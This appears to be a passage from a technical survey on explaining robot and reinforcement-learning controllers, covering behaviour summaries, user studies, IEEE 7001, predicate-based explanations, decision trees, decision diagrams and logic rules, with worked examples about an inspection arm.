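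At a minimum, a summary must tell readers which actions to expect in which regions. Even a perfect list of these can leave out the order of events. A reader can work out that the inspection arm scans a part before pushing it only by following how each action changes the state. This becomes harder with several robots. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) notes that showing each robot's most likely sequence of tasks side by side can mislead, because those sequences may not occur together. Suppose two arms share a scanner. In 40% of runs only the first arm uses it, in 40% only the second does, and in 20% both do. Each arm uses the scanner in 60% of runs, so separate summaries would suggest that both normally use it in the same run, although that is the least common of the three cases.

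A summary also has to capture outcomes. It could predict the arm's action correctly in every state, for a fidelity of 1, without mentioning that frequent passers-by can keep the arm from ever finishing a push. Liu and colleagues label each group of states in their diagrams with how long the robot will take to reach its goal from there and how likely it is to fail.

People beside a robot also care about how it moves. "Push" could mean a slow nudge or a sudden swing, and a controller that sends speeds and forces to its motors has no short list of actions. Requiring an exact match makes little sense for such a controller, so a test of fidelity needs a tolerance, for example that the predicted speed of the arm is within 10% of the actual speed. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, consider it important that a care robot never frightens a vulnerable person, and a list of the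 robot's actions would not show whether it does.

Baier and colleagues list more things that may need explaining, including the robot's objectives, its learning algorithm and the physical limits of its body. Someone who only wants to predict what the robot will do needs to know the physical limits but not the algorithm. For example, "it pushes faulty parts into the bin" is an overstatement if the arm cannot move parts heavier than two kilograms.

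Finally, a summary should make clear which situations the evidence does not cover. If no test run included two people at the belt, readers need to know, because otherwise they will probably assume the rule for one person also applies to two.

### Testing what people understand

Everything so far compares a summary with a controller. Researchers have also tested, in several ways, whether people learn anything from the summary.

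The most direct test is to have people predict what the robot will do. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, participants studied a controller's actions in example states, 24 in a grid world and 12 in a simulator of HIV treatment, then predicted its actions in states they had not seen. The grid-world test left out states in which several actions were equally good, because a participant could give a sensible answer there and still be marked wrong. The score uses the fidelity formula with the person's predictions in place of the summary's, so it also depends on the choice of test states.

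Liu and colleagues asked people to use a diagram to identify both the robot's current state and its next action. People were right 80% of the time with the new diagrams, compared with 10% with the next best method. At least one of the two older methods produces diagrams without word labels, so much of this gap may be due to how easy the diagrams are to read.

A prediction test should also include a group that sees no summary. Many people would guess without a summary that an industrial arm stops for a person, so a correct guess doesn't show that the summary taught them anything. Situations where the robot does something unexpected are more informative.

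In an identification test, participants match a summary to the controller it describes. Admoni and colleagues showed people a summary and three 20-second videos, one of which showed the right controller. Random guesses would be right a third of the time. One obvious difference between the controllers can be enough to pass this test, particularly if one of them acts at random, as one did in this study.

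In other experiments, people judge which of two controllers is better, as in Huber and colleagues' study with Pacman. This test suits someone choosing between two products. It requires less knowledge than prediction, since a single blunder may reveal the weaker controller, but the summaries must bring out the differences. *I Don't Think So* (2021) notes that summaries made separately for each controller can look alike even if one is far more capable, because both may act the same way in the situations chosen for display.

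People's preference between summaries is the easiest thing to measure, but it can be a poor guide to what they have learned. Admoni and colleagues found that 75.5% of their 192 participants preferred a written summary to a video of selected moments, but the two groups did not differ significantly in the identification test. Readers of the text were more confident about one of the three controllers but not significantly more accurate. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, a new kind of summary helped people answer questions about how a team of robots coordinated, but they showed only a limited preference for it in their ratings, perhaps because they were used to flowcharts, which the older summaries resembled.

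If a summary is meant to keep workers out of the way of a moving arm, testing whether readers can predict what the arm will do, including when people are nearby, gives much better evidence that the summary works than a high rating does. Readers' preferences still matter, because a summary doesn't help people who won't read it.

### "What would you do if" explanations in IEEE 7001

An international standard already includes a requirement close to a behaviour summary. *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (Winfield, Watson and colleagues, 2022) defines levels of transparency for several groups of people, including users, safety certifiers and accident investigators. The IEEE, an association of engineers, accepted the standard as IEEE 7001-2021 in December 2021 and published it in March 2022.

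Winfield and colleagues describe the draft's levels for robot users. Level 1 is a behaviour summary in the form of a manual, which explains how the robot will behave in different circumstances. Level 2 is an interactive visualisation or simulation, and level 3 lets the user ask "why did you just do that?" Level 4 requires a function that answers questions of the form "what would you do if …?", such as what a care robot would do if its user fell down. A robot can meet level 4 without meeting the levels below it. In 2021 the drafters considered levels 3 and 4 beyond the state of the art in robotics.

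In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) quote level 4's general wording, which covers software as well as robots: a "brief and immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation". They worked from the August 2021 draft but found no significant changes in the relevant parts of the published version.

An assessor only has to establish whether the function is demonstrably present. The levels do not specify how many situations the assessor should try or how often the robot's answers must be right. The standard does define transparency as the transfer of truthful information, and it warns against statements that are technically true but framed to mislead, so a robot that gave false answers would not meet the definition.

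Designers who would have to build such functions found the level descriptions vague. Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 designers of automated systems. Fourteen said they were likely to provide level 4, compared with ten each for levels 2, 3 and 5. The researchers also interviewed 22 of the designers about levels 1 to 3, and over half thought the descriptions did not contain enough information to build from. One engineer could not tell whether a given product would meet level 1.

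*Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) had earlier suggested answering such questions by giving the user access to the robot's own internal simulation. A robot without one could use an external simulator. But a question in everyday words usually covers many states, while a simulation starts from one. Suppose a worker asks the inspection arm that stops for people only when the belt is at full speed, "What would you do if I came within half a metre?" If the program simulates one case at full speed, it will answer that the arm would stop. This is true in only 800 of the 8,000 states the question covers. The program has to simulate several speeds and describe how the results differ to give the right answer, which is that the arm stops only if the belt is at full speed.

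## Answering questions about a controller in sentences built from predicates

When a worker asks an inspection arm what it would do if someone came within half a metre, the question covers thousands of states. To answer it, a program has to find those states, look up the robot's action in each, and summarise the results in a sentence short enough to remember. Hayes and Shah's 2017 system does this using a record of the robot's past behaviour and a list of predicates, and it answers with the shortest combination of predicates that fits the record.

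### Recording what the robot does

A programmer first annotates the robot's code to mark which functions count as actions, such as the one that makes an arm inspect a part, and which variables to record. The software then records the values of those variables before and after each marked function runs (Han, Allspaw and colleagues, 2019, *Towards A Robot Explanation System*).

The program joins these snapshots into a graph. Each point is a state the robot has been in, and each arrow is an action that took it from one state to another. The program then uses only the graph, so it does not matter whether a table, a neural network or hand-written rules chose the actions. However, someone must be able to edit the code around the controller, and answers can include only variables that someone has marked.

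The programmer also writes the predicates. Each consists of a test on the recorded variables and two phrases, one for when the test is true and one for when it is false. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios* (Iucci, 2021) applies the method to a simulated warehouse robot using six predicates, three for the distance to the nearest obstacle and three for the robot's speed. One predicate has the phrases "the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone" and "the nearest obstacle is not in the critical zone", but its test, as printed in the thesis, checks whether the robot's speed is fast. This is probably a slip in the write-up, since the results make sense. But the program could not detect such a mistake, and would turn data about speed into fluent sentences about obstacles.

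### Finding the shortest description

One of Hayes and Shah's test robots inspects parts that arrive on a feed. Three predicates are enough to show how the system describes it: F (the feed is on), D (the robot has detected a part) and R (a part is within reach). Each state then becomes a pattern of three digits, in that order, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Suppose the record looks like this:

| F D R | Situation | Recorded action |
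|---|---|---|
| 111 | Feed on, part detected, part within reach | Inspect |
| 110 | Feed on, part detected, nothing within reach | Something else |
| 100 | Feed on, nothing detected or within reach | Something else |
| 011 | Feed off, part detected, part within reach | Something else |
| 010 | Feed off, part detected, nothing within reach | Something else |
| 000 | Feed off, nothing detected or within reach | Something else |
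| 101 | Feed on, nothing detected, part within reach | Never seen |
| 001 | Feed off, nothing detected, part within reach | Never seen |

A description that answers "When do you inspect?" must include 111 and exclude the five patterns in which the robot did something else. It may include or exclude 101 and 001, because neither choice contradicts the record.

The program uses the Quine-McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical expressions. The algorithm takes the target pattern and the two unseen ones, and merges any two that differ in a single digit, replacing that digit with a dash. 111 and 101 merge into 1-1, while 101 and 001 merge into -01. These two results can't be merged further because their dashes are in different places. The algorithm then picks the fewest merged patterns that cover every target. Only 1-1 covers 111. The dash means that D can have either value,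 so the result is "F and R", meaning that the robot inspects when the feed is on and a part is within reach. The sentence that Hayes and Shah's system printed for this robot also leaves out whether it has detected a part.

Some answers need an "or". The five patterns in which the robot does something else reduce to 0-- and --0, so it does something else when the feed is off or when no part is within reach. Logicians call this form disjunctive normal form. It is a list of alternatives joined by "or", where each alternative is one or more conditions joined by "and".

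### Claims about cases nobody has seen

"F and R" is shorter than "F and D and R" only because it also covers 101, where the feed is on and the part is within reach but not detected. It implies that the robot would inspect the part anyway, which nothing in the record supports. If the robot's code requires a detected part, the shorter sentence overstates when the robot will inspect, and a technician who relied on it might not think to check the camera when the robot stops inspecting.

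How much this matters depends on why the pattern never came up. If the software can only judge whether a part is within reach after detecting it, 101 cannot occur, and leaving out D does no harm. Similarly, Iucci's six predicates allow 64 patterns, but only nine can occur, because the nearest obstacle is always in exactly one of three zones and the speed in exactly one of three ranges, so the algorithm can safely fill in the other 55 in whatever way gives the shortest sentence. But if 101 is missing only because nobody covered the camera during the recording, the sentence hides a gap in the recorded data, because the algorithm treats impossible patterns and unrecorded ones alike.

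With more predicates, a short sentence can cover many patterns that the robot has never encountered. Ten predicates allow 1,024 patterns of true and false values, and a sentence with two conditions covers 256 of them.

There may be more than one shortest description. Suppose that every time a robot moved, the feed was on and the robot had detected a part, and every time it stayed still, neither was true. "I move when the feed is on" and "I move when I have detected a part" fit this record equally well, but they make opposite predictions when only one of the conditions holds. A user who reads only one of these sentences can't tell that the other fits just as well.

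In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) adapted the method to teams of robots. They call their graph of recorded behaviour "sound" because every arrow corresponds to at least one decision that the controller made. That guarantee does not extend to a sentence that also covers unseen patterns.

A program could reduce the problem by listing the unseen patterns that its answer covers. An engineer with a simulator could then try them. For the inspection robot, this would take only one kind of test, in which the engineer turns the feed on, puts a part within reach, and blocks the camera. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (2026) suggests a similar check, as future work, for agents that learn rules about their surroundings. The agent would bring about a rule's conditions to see whether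 the rule holds.

### Three kinds of question

Hayes and Shah's system answers three kinds of question: "When do you …?", "Why didn't you …?" and "What will you do when …?" The procedure for the inspection robot answers "When do you inspect?"

To answer "Why didn't you …?", the program compares the robot's current state with the states in which it does take the action. Boggess and colleagues make the current state the only target and exclude the states where the action occurs. If the inspection robot is in state 110 and someone asks why it didn't inspect, the shortest description that fits 110 but not 111 is "no part is within reach". Iucci's answers use the template "I did not {action} because {difference}", followed by a description of when the robot does take the action.

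At 010, the feed is off and no part is within reach. Either fact alone distinguishes this state from 111, so the shortest reason includes only one of them. A worker who is told that the feed is off might switch it on, which leads to 110, where the robot still doesn't inspect. The worker could avoid this by reading the second half of the answer, "I inspect when the feed is on and a part is within reach".

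To answer "What will you do when …?", the program collects the recorded states that match the user's condition and groups them by action. It then describes each group, leaving out whatever the user specified. When Iucci asked what the warehouse robot does when it is moving fast, the program answered that the robot stops if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone, slows down if it is in the warning zone and speeds up if it is in the safe zone. If the user specifies no condition, the same procedure describes the whole controller.

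This third question is close to the "what would you do if …?" function in IEEE 7001, but the program looks up all the matching states in its record instead of simulating one. Users can only ask about conditions that have a predicate. For example, a worker cannot ask what happens when two people are near the belt if the predicates only cover the nearest person.

### Hayes and Shah's tests

Hayes and Shah tried the system on three tasks: making deliveries on a four-by-four grid, balancing a pole on a moving cart, and inspecting parts. They compared its summaries with descriptions written by experts.

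Agreement between the summaries and the experts' descriptions is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the experts described how to succeed at the task, not what the particular controller had learned. An expert might write that one balances a pole by pushing the cart in the direction the pole leans. A trained network could follow this rule nearly everywhere but push the wrong way when the cart is near the end of its track. A summary that repeated the expert's sentence would then be wrong about the network. A better test would measure how well the printed summary matches the controller's behaviour in states outside the record.

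The three tests show that one procedure can handle controllers with very different internals. They provide less support for the claim that the system helps non-experts find faults, because Hayes and Shah did not report a user study.

Struckmeier, Racca and Kyrki (2019) did involve users in *Autonomous Generation of Robust and Focused Explanations for Robot Policies*. *Teacher-Learner Interaction for Robot Active Learning* (2020), a dissertation that incorporates their paper, describes a method that explains any kind of controller in natural language, and a study of how these explanations affect people's understanding of the robot's policy. The work grew out of research on robots that learn from human teachers, where it had become clear that users needed tools that show them a robot's decisions.

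The "focused" in their title is a sensible aim, because even the shortest expression can contain irrelevant details. When Boggess and colleagues applied Hayes and Shah's method directly to a simulated rescue team, the answer to a question about rescuing a victim also mentioned an unrelated fire and obstacle. The algorithm looks for whatever separates the recorded states, and the fire can help to separate them if a robot happened to carry out all its rescues before anyone put the fire out.

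### A warehouse robot in four sentences

Iucci published a complete summary and the counts behind it, so readers can check one against the other. The controller was a neural network that adjusted the robot's speed by choosing one of 12 factors, from 0 (stop) to 1.4. Iucci grouped the factors into four actions, and the robot's situations into nine states defined by its speed and the zone of the nearest obstacle. The critical zone extended to about 30 centimetres from the robot and the warning zone to about 62. The program assigned each state the action the robot had chosen most often there, and produced four sentences. The table paraphrases them and gives the share of recorded decisions for which each was right.

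| Sentence | Decisions covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if the nearest obstacle is in the critical zone | 9,019 | 46% |
| Slow down if it is in the warning zone | 17,016 | 31% |
| Keep the same speed if it is in the safe zone and the robot is slow | 9,959 | 33% |
| Speed up if it is in the safe zone and the robot is not slow | 16,239 | 35% |

Overall, the summary matches 35% of the 52,233 decisions. Always guessing "slow down" would match 29%.

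People near the robot would care most about the sentence on stopping. Readers couldn't tell from the summary that the robot chose to speed up in 15% of decisions when an obstacle was in the critical zone. Almost half of its stops (3,932 of 8,106) happened when the obstacle was farther away. "I stop in 46% of decisions when an obstacle is in the critical zone, and in 9% otherwise" would be slightly longer but much less misleading.

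Part of the mismatch comes from the data. Iucci recorded the decisions while the network was still learning, although without the random actions that training requires, so the counts mix earlier and later versions of the controller. Iucci also left out the direction of the nearest obstacle to keep the number of states small. The predicates therefore did not distinguish obstacles ahead from those behind, so a robot that consistently stops only for obstacles ahead would look erratic in this record, however the answers were worded.

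The same record can support a different answer. Boggess and colleagues count a state as a target if the robots have taken the action there at least once. By that rule, all nine states are targets for stopping in the record of Iucci's robot, so the answer to "When do you stop?" would be that it may stop at any time. Both rules describe the record correctly, but one identifies what the robot does most often and the other identifies anything it has ever done. If an answer doesn't specify which rule it follows, readers may assume it means "always".

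Answers to "Why didn't you …?" have the same problem. Iucci asked why the robot had sped up instead of slowing down when it was at medium speed and the nearest obstacle was in the safe zone. The program answered that the obstacle was in the safe zone. But in that state the robot sped up in 32% of decisions and slowed down in 31%, so the zone cannot be the reason it did one and not the other. Iucci acknowledges that the method fails when the robot does not take its most frequent action, and suggests using the rewards to explain such decisions instead.

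Iucci still found the summary useful for debugging. It described the robot as keeping its speed when it was slow and had no obstacle nearby, which wastes time, so Iucci proposed adding a penalty for this to the reward function. But the robot chose this action only slightly more often than the others, keeping its speed in 3,258 decisions, speeding up in 3,092 and slowing down in 3,019. The clearer fault is that it had hardly learned to prefer any action in this state.

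The answer for an earlier version of the network, trained for only 1,000 steps, was more alarming. When moving fast, the robot would speed up if the nearest obstacle was in the critical zone and slow down otherwise. The published percentages correspond to 33 decisions with a fast robot and an obstacle in the critical zone, of which 15 were to speed up and 12 to slow down. If two of the 15 had been to slow down instead, the answer would have changed, though a robot that sped up in 13 of 33 such cases would have been almost as dangerous.

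### More predicates and approximate answers

Finer predicates, such as one for the direction of the obstacle, would help separate cases like these, but they also make exact minimisation much slower. Each alternative in the answer can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false or leave it out, so n predicates allow 3ⁿ combinations, which is 59,049 for ten predicates and about 3.5 billion for twenty. Boggess and colleagues' bound on the running time grows almost as fast. They reduce the work by considering only the predicates relevant to the question, which also removes the irrelevant fire from the answer. However, somebody has to supply the knowledge of the task that the program uses to determine relevance.

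*Fanoos* (2020), a system for explaining learned controllers and other models, selects predicates to cover a region by using a score rather than an exact search. It then removes predicates that the rest make redundant. Its answers are also alternatives joined by "or", but they may not be the shortest possible.

In *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025) replaced the Quine-McCluskey algorithm with an integer program, a type of optimisation problem that fast general-purpose software can solve. Their system, SPEAR, corrects people who are acting on wrong information. In their main example, someone is trying to leave a burning building without knowing where the fires are, and SPEAR looks for a short warning that will lead them to a safe exit.

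SPEAR starts with a list of candidate predicates, including ready-made combinations such as "in the central hallway and has a fire extinguisher". Each candidate j has a cost cⱼ, for example the length of its phrase, and a variable xⱼ that is 1 if the warning includes it and 0 if not. Let vⱼ be the number of states on the desired route that the candidate covers. The program minimises

Σ cⱼxⱼ + L × Σ vⱼxⱼ,

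where L is a large penalty, on the condition that at least one chosen candidate covers every state the warning must mention. "The centre hallway is on fire" can therefore be the best warning even if only part of the hallway is burning, because it is short and keeps the person away from the flames without blocking the way to the exit.

The same formula can describe a controller if vⱼ counts the patterns that the description ought to exclude. For the inspection robot, let the cost be the number of conditions. "A part is within reach" has one condition but wrongly covers 011, so its total is 1 + L. "The feed is on and a part is within reach" has two conditions and covers none of the excluded patterns, so its total is 2. The longer description has the lower total if L is greater than 1, and the shorter one does if L is less than 1. A designer can therefore decide how much accuracy to give up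 for brevity by setting L. The description still leaves out detection, since covering 101 adds no penalty.

In tests with nearly 10,000 candidates, SPEAR found a low-cost warning within 50 seconds. Tabrez and colleagues report that the Quine-McCluskey approach takes about 60 to 120 seconds with ten predicates on similar hardware, and that its running time grows exponentially while SPEAR's grew linearly. This comparison may overstate SPEAR's advantage, because its candidates can include any combination of the basic predicates, and 13 basic predicates produce 8,191 combinations. If the list has to contain all of them, it still grows exponentially with the number of basic predicates. SPEAR has a clearer advantage when no exact description exists, since Quine-McCluskey then fails and SPEAR can still return an approximate one.

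Across five tasks, twelve graduate researchers in AI and robotics compared three styles of explanation: raw coordinates, an exact description in words, and a looser description in words. For a robot clearing a table, the exact description included a warning against putting the red cereal and the purple cereal in the bin, while the looser one referred only to "cereals". Nine of the twelve researchers said they would choose the looser style for further tasks. In the two simplest tasks, which involved finding a path through a grid, they tended to rate the coordinates higher than the exact description.

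The participants rated the explanations after seeing the best course of action, so the study measured which explanations they liked, not whether they could predict anything. Looser wording is riskier in a behaviour summary than in a warning. Someone warned away from an entire hallway because of a fire at one end loses a little time, but the summary "the arm stops when anything is near it" could get someone hurt if the arm stops only for people on one side.

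### Where the predicates come from

All of these systems need someone to supply the vocabulary. Han and colleagues class Hayes and Shah's annotations among manual methods, which they consider time-consuming and hard to generalise. They also advise developers who write explanations into their code to keep new users in mind and avoid tying the wording too closely to the implementation. Boggess and colleagues assume that the predicates already exist, as do Tabrez and colleagues.

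Robot planners use predicates to represent what each action requires and changes, and several recent systems invent these predicates automatically. In *Learning Compositional Behaviors from Demonstration and Language* (2025), a language model proposes predicates from a list of the objects in a scene and a demonstration of the task with accompanying text. Across three sets of tasks, including boiling water and making tea, it proposed close matches for 28 of the 30 predicates an expert had defined.

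Besides a name for each predicate, the program needs a way to work out when it is true. *ExoPredicator* (2025) uses a language model to propose concepts from recorded demonstrations and then write each one as a test in Python. *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) presents UniPred, which trains neural networks to do the testing, including from camera images. This could help with controllers that go straight from pixels to motor commands and have no named variables to annotate. However, a neural network's errors can be harder to spot than a mistake in a line of code, and they would carry over into any sentence that uses the predicate.

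The 2026 work on dynamic predicate invention builds new predicates from existing ones while an agent explores, but people still design the basic ones by hand.

These systems choose predicates that help a robot plan, but a co-worker may need different ones. *ExoPredicator*'s instructions to its language model forbid predicates based purely on the positions of things. That may be sensible for a planner, which can leave exact positions to other software, but for someone standing beside a robot arm, "a person is within half a metre" may be the most important predicate.

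## Trees and diagrams that divide the state space by action

A decision tree covers the whole state space, whereas each sentence that Hayes and Shah's system builds from predicates answers a single question. The tree's tests lead each state to exactly one leaf, which is labelled with an action, so the leaves divide the state space into regions without overlaps or gaps. The program that builds the tree also chooses the thresholds for the tests, so nobody has to choose a distance such as half a metre in advance. Saulières found 17 works that use a tree as a surrogate model for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, more than use any other kind of surrogate.

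### How a program grows a tree

Suppose a more cautious inspection arm stops when a person is within half a metre, or within one metre while the belt is at one of its three highest settings. To keep the example to two variables, assume the part under the camera is always faulty, so the arm pushes whenever it does not stop. The 20 distance steps and 10 belt settings give 200 states. The arm stops in 26 and pushes in 174.

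A standard program called CART starts from a list of these states and actions. It tries every threshold on each variable and keeps the one that best separates the actions. To measure how mixed a group of states is, it uses the Gini impurity,

G = 1 − Σ pₐ², summed over all actions a,

where pₐ is the share of the states in which the controller takes action a. G is 0 if all the states have the same action. For the 200 states it is 1 − 0.13² − 0.87² = 0.226. Testing whether a person is within half a metre produces two groups with an average impurity of 0.058, weighted by their sizes. Testing for one metre gives 0.091, and testing for the three highest belt settings gives 0.222. The program therefore begins with half a metre.

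The arm stops in all 20 states within half a metre, so they form a finished leaf. The program repeats the procedure on the other 180 states and splits them at one metre. Beyond that distance the arm always pushes, which gives another leaf. Belt speed separates the remaining 20 states, for a total of four leaves:

| Distance to the nearest person | Belt setting | Action | States |
|---|---|---|---|
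| Up to 0.5 m | Any | Stop | 20 |
| Over 0.5 m, up to 1 m | 8 to 10 | Stop | 6 |
| Over 0.5 m, up to 1 m | 1 to 7 | Push | 14 |
| Over 1 m | Any | Push | 160 |

A reader can find out when the arm stops by joining the conditions for the two "stop" leaves with "or". This gives the same kind of sentence as predicate minimisation.

With only the split at half a metre, the tree matches the arm in 194 of the 200 states, or 97%, but misses the extra stops at high belt speeds. Adding the split at one metre does not raise this figure, because the arm mostly pushes on both sides of it, and only the split on belt speed improves the match. A program that stopped splitting as soon as a split failed to improve fidelity would therefore never find the belt-speed rule. Programs choose one split at a time because finding the smallest possible tree is much harder. Ashok and colleagues point out that it is NP-complete,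 so no known method solves it quickly in every case.

If the program works from a log, common situations count for more than rare ones. If the number of leaves is also limited, the program may use them all for situations that occur every minute and leave out those that occur once a month.

### Adding outcomes and movement

A tree built only from actions does not distinguish a push that will succeed from one that a passer-by will soon interrupt. Bewley and Lawry (2021), in *TRIPLETREE*, extended CART to capture such differences. They record states, actions and rewards in order, and calculate two more quantities for each moment. The value is the total reward from that moment on, with later rewards counting slightly less. The change is how much each state variable differs one step later. Their program scores a possible split by

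θ₁ × (drop in action impurity) + θ₂ × (drop in value impurity) + θ₃ × (drop in change impurity).

For values and changes, impurity means variance. The program divides each drop in impurity by the impurity of the whole data set, so that the drops for actions, values and changes are comparable, and the user sets their weights θ. With weights of 1, 0 and 0, the result is an ordinary tree of actions. Otherwise, each leaf also predicts the future reward and the direction in which the state is moving. The program also counts how often the controller passes from each leaf to each other leaf. The method requires a defined reward, but not the controller's own action values.

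Bewley and Lawry first tested the program on a simulated vehicle on a straight road between two walls. The state is the vehicle's position and speed, and the controller can accelerate left or right. They defined four versions of the reward, computed the best controller for each on a grid of 30 by 30 states, and recorded 10,000 decisions per controller. When action, value and change had equal weight, trees with 200 leaves predicted actions and changes almost as well as trees built to predict only one of them. Predictions of value lost more accuracy, so they chose a weight of 0.6 for value and 0.2 for each of the others.

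Coloured maps of the leaves showed some odd behaviour. Under one reward, the vehicle accelerated towards a wall in an isolated region where it could no longer avoid a crash, since speed earned points in the meantime. Such a map is easy to read, but the tree behind it is not a short summary, as it has 200 leaves for a grid of 900 cells. One sentence the program generated gives the action for positions between 1.1 and 1.32 and speeds between 0.021 and 0.045, which is less than 1% of the state space.

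A simulated spacecraft was a harder test, with eight state variables and two engines that can fire at any strength within a range. Bewley and Lawry chose a tree with 450 leaves, based on its errors on data they had held back, and drew maps of two variables at a time, averaging over the other six. The task is symmetrical, but the controller did worse when it approached from the right. They followed its likely moves from leaf to leaf and found that it took a wider route from that side, sometimes missed the landing zone and then had to shuffle along the ground. A tree of actions alone would not have revealed this. However, Bewley and Lawry had designed the method themselves, and they did not test whether anyone else could find the fault from the same maps.

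### Copies that are only roughly right

A surrogate tree can go badly wrong outside the situations in its data. *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that the best trained controller for balancing a pole on a moving cart reached the maximum score of 500, while a standard tree fitted to its states and actions averaged only 66 when it controlled the cart. Small errors probably led the tree into states that the original controller never visited. A surrogate doesn't have to control the robot to describe it, so the low score does not prove that the tree was wrong about ordinary situations, but it suggests that such a tree is unreliable for unusual ones.

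The same work also trains trees to control the robot directly, so no surrogate is needed. On the pole-balancing task, such a tree had an average score of 499.5 even after the researchers simplified its tests to make them readable. On the spacecraft task, simplifying the tests lowered the average score from 97.9 to −88. This approach only helps with robots whose makers agree to use a tree as the controller.

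### Exact trees

Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020), in *dtControl*, avoid approximation altogether. Their program starts from a complete table of states and permitted actions, which automatic design tools can produce. It keeps splitting until all the states in a leaf have the same permitted actions, so the tree has a fidelity of 1 over the whole table. The price is size:

| Controller | States | Leaves in the exact tree | Leaves after keeping one action per state |
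|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 271 | 127 | 6 |
| Heating for ten rooms | 26,244 | 8,649 | 4 |
| Cruise control | 295,615 | 494 | 2 |
| Truck with trailer | 1,386,211 | 169,195 | 21,598 |
| Aircraft | 2,135,056 | 456,929 | Already one action per state |

Most of these controllers permit several actions in some states. For the figures in the last column, the program keeps only one action per state. Before each split, it gives every state whichever of its permitted actions is most common among the states it is about to divide. Neighbouring states then tend to share an action, so the tree needs fewer leaves.

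The heating controller runs two heaters in a building with ten rooms. In the four-leaf tree, each heater is on exactly when the temperature in one particular room is 20.625 degrees or lower. This rule is easy to understand, and it led the researchers to notice that the building needs temperature sensors in only two of the ten rooms.

However, the small tree describes a new controller, which takes only some of the actions that the old one permitted. If the building still runs on the original table and chooses among the permitted actions differently, the rule about 20.625 degrees may be wrong. The difference is clear in the cruise control example, where the two-leaf tree only slows the car until it reaches its minimum speed. This is safe, but the original controller could also keep up with the car in front.

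The 11-node tree for the cruise control, by contrast, preserves every permitted action. Simple thresholds on speed and distance had produced 987 nodes, so Ashok and colleagues reduced the tree by using expert knowledge of the task to supply tests based on the equations of motion.

### Merging the repeated parts of a tree

Trees often repeat the same series of tests. Suppose the cautious arm applies its rules about people when the part is hot, or when the part is cold but the safety gate is open, and otherwise ignores people. A tree needs eight tests: one for the part, one for the gate, and two copies of the three tests on distance and belt speed. A diagram needs only five, because both routes can lead to a single copy of those three tests.

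Engineers have long used binary decision diagrams, which merge repeated parts in this way, to store large tables. These diagrams usually represent numbers as binary digits and test one digit at a time. Checking whether a temperature is at most 19 takes at least five such tests, none of which means much to a reader. Chakraborty, Dubslaff and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams*, replace the digits with the predicates from an exact decision tree. Their program works in four steps:

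1. It collects the tree's predicates and treats each as a single yes-or-no variable.
2. It puts the predicates in one order for all routes and merges identical subdiagrams. It then swaps neighbouring predicates to look for an order that makes the diagram smaller.
3. It removes contradictory branches. For example, once a test has established that nobody is within one metre, a later branch for a person within half a metre can never apply.
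4. It merges parts that differ only in states missing from the table.

The last step is harmless if the missing states can never arise. If they can arise but the table omits them, the diagram may give the wrong action there, just as a sentence from predicate minimisation can be wrong about unrecorded patterns.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the program on 25 controllers. Ordinary binary decision diagrams are usually much larger than trees, and the new diagrams closed 88% of this gap on average. For one wireless network controller, the ordinary diagram had 6,591 tests, the tree 1,684 and the new diagram 1,824, so the new diagram closed 97% of the gap. The average leaves out three controllers for which the tree was larger than the ordinary diagram and the new diagram was the smallest of all.

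The results are less impressive against trees. The new diagrams were smaller for eight controllers, the same size for eight and larger for nine. In all eight ties, the diagram contained no shared parts. The diagrams were 16% smaller than trees by geometric mean, but most of that reduction comes from the heating controller, where the number of tests fell from 8,648 to 344. Without it, the average reduction would be about 4%. A diagram with 344 tests is still far too large to read as a summary, although it preserves every action that the original controller permits.

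Merging also makes diagrams harder to follow. Each leaf of a tree has one list of conditions, but several routes may lead to the same point in a diagram, so a reader who wants to know when the arm stops has to trace them all. Chakraborty and colleagues argue that smaller diagrams are easier to understand, but they did not test this with users.

### Logical rules learned from examples

Inductive logic programming learns rules from examples, using predicates that people supply. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) use it to describe trained controllers. They translate each recorded state into predicates, then label the controller's action as correct and all other actions as incorrect. The program then searches for the shortest set of rules that accounts for the examples.

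These rules can refer to objects in general. In a simulated road junction with up to 15 vehicles, one rule can apply to any vehicle that is crossing, whereas an ordinary tree would need separate tests for each vehicle. In a simulated warehouse where two robots fetch shelves, the program learned that a robot goes forward when it is carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.

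The warehouse rules account for little of what the robots did, although they look sensible. Veronese and colleagues measured the activation rate, the share of the robot's actions that the rules also predict in the same state, and found that it rose from about 8% to almost 30% during training. The measure doesn't penalise wrong predictions, so rules that allowed every action in every state would score 100%. Rules for picking up and putting down shelves did best, and still did fairly well in larger warehouses. The researchers suggest that movements are harder to describe because a robot can often get the same result with different ones, such as turning left three times instead of right once. Someone who saw only the rules couldn't tell that the ones about shelves were more reliable.

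Veronese and colleagues also compare rule sets by their wording and by the actions they predict. At the road junction, the wording kept changing during training even after the predictions had become fairly stable. Two differently worded summaries may therefore describe nearly the same behaviour, so anyone comparing a robot before and after an update should compare the predictions.

### What the methods require

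A tree needs fewer leaves when its tests suit the controller. Suppose an arm stops when the distance to a person, in quarter-metres, is smaller than the belt setting. A tree that tests one variable at a time needs a different distance threshold for nearly every setting, whereas a tree that can compare the two variables needs only the test "distance is smaller than setting". Saulières describes several programs that allow such comparisons by testing weighted sums of variables. The sums are often less natural than the one in this example, and Ashok and colleagues warn that automatically chosen weights can make a tree harder to explain. Their program lets users favour simple tests, for instance by accepting a weighted sum only if it separates the actions at least twice as well as a simple test.

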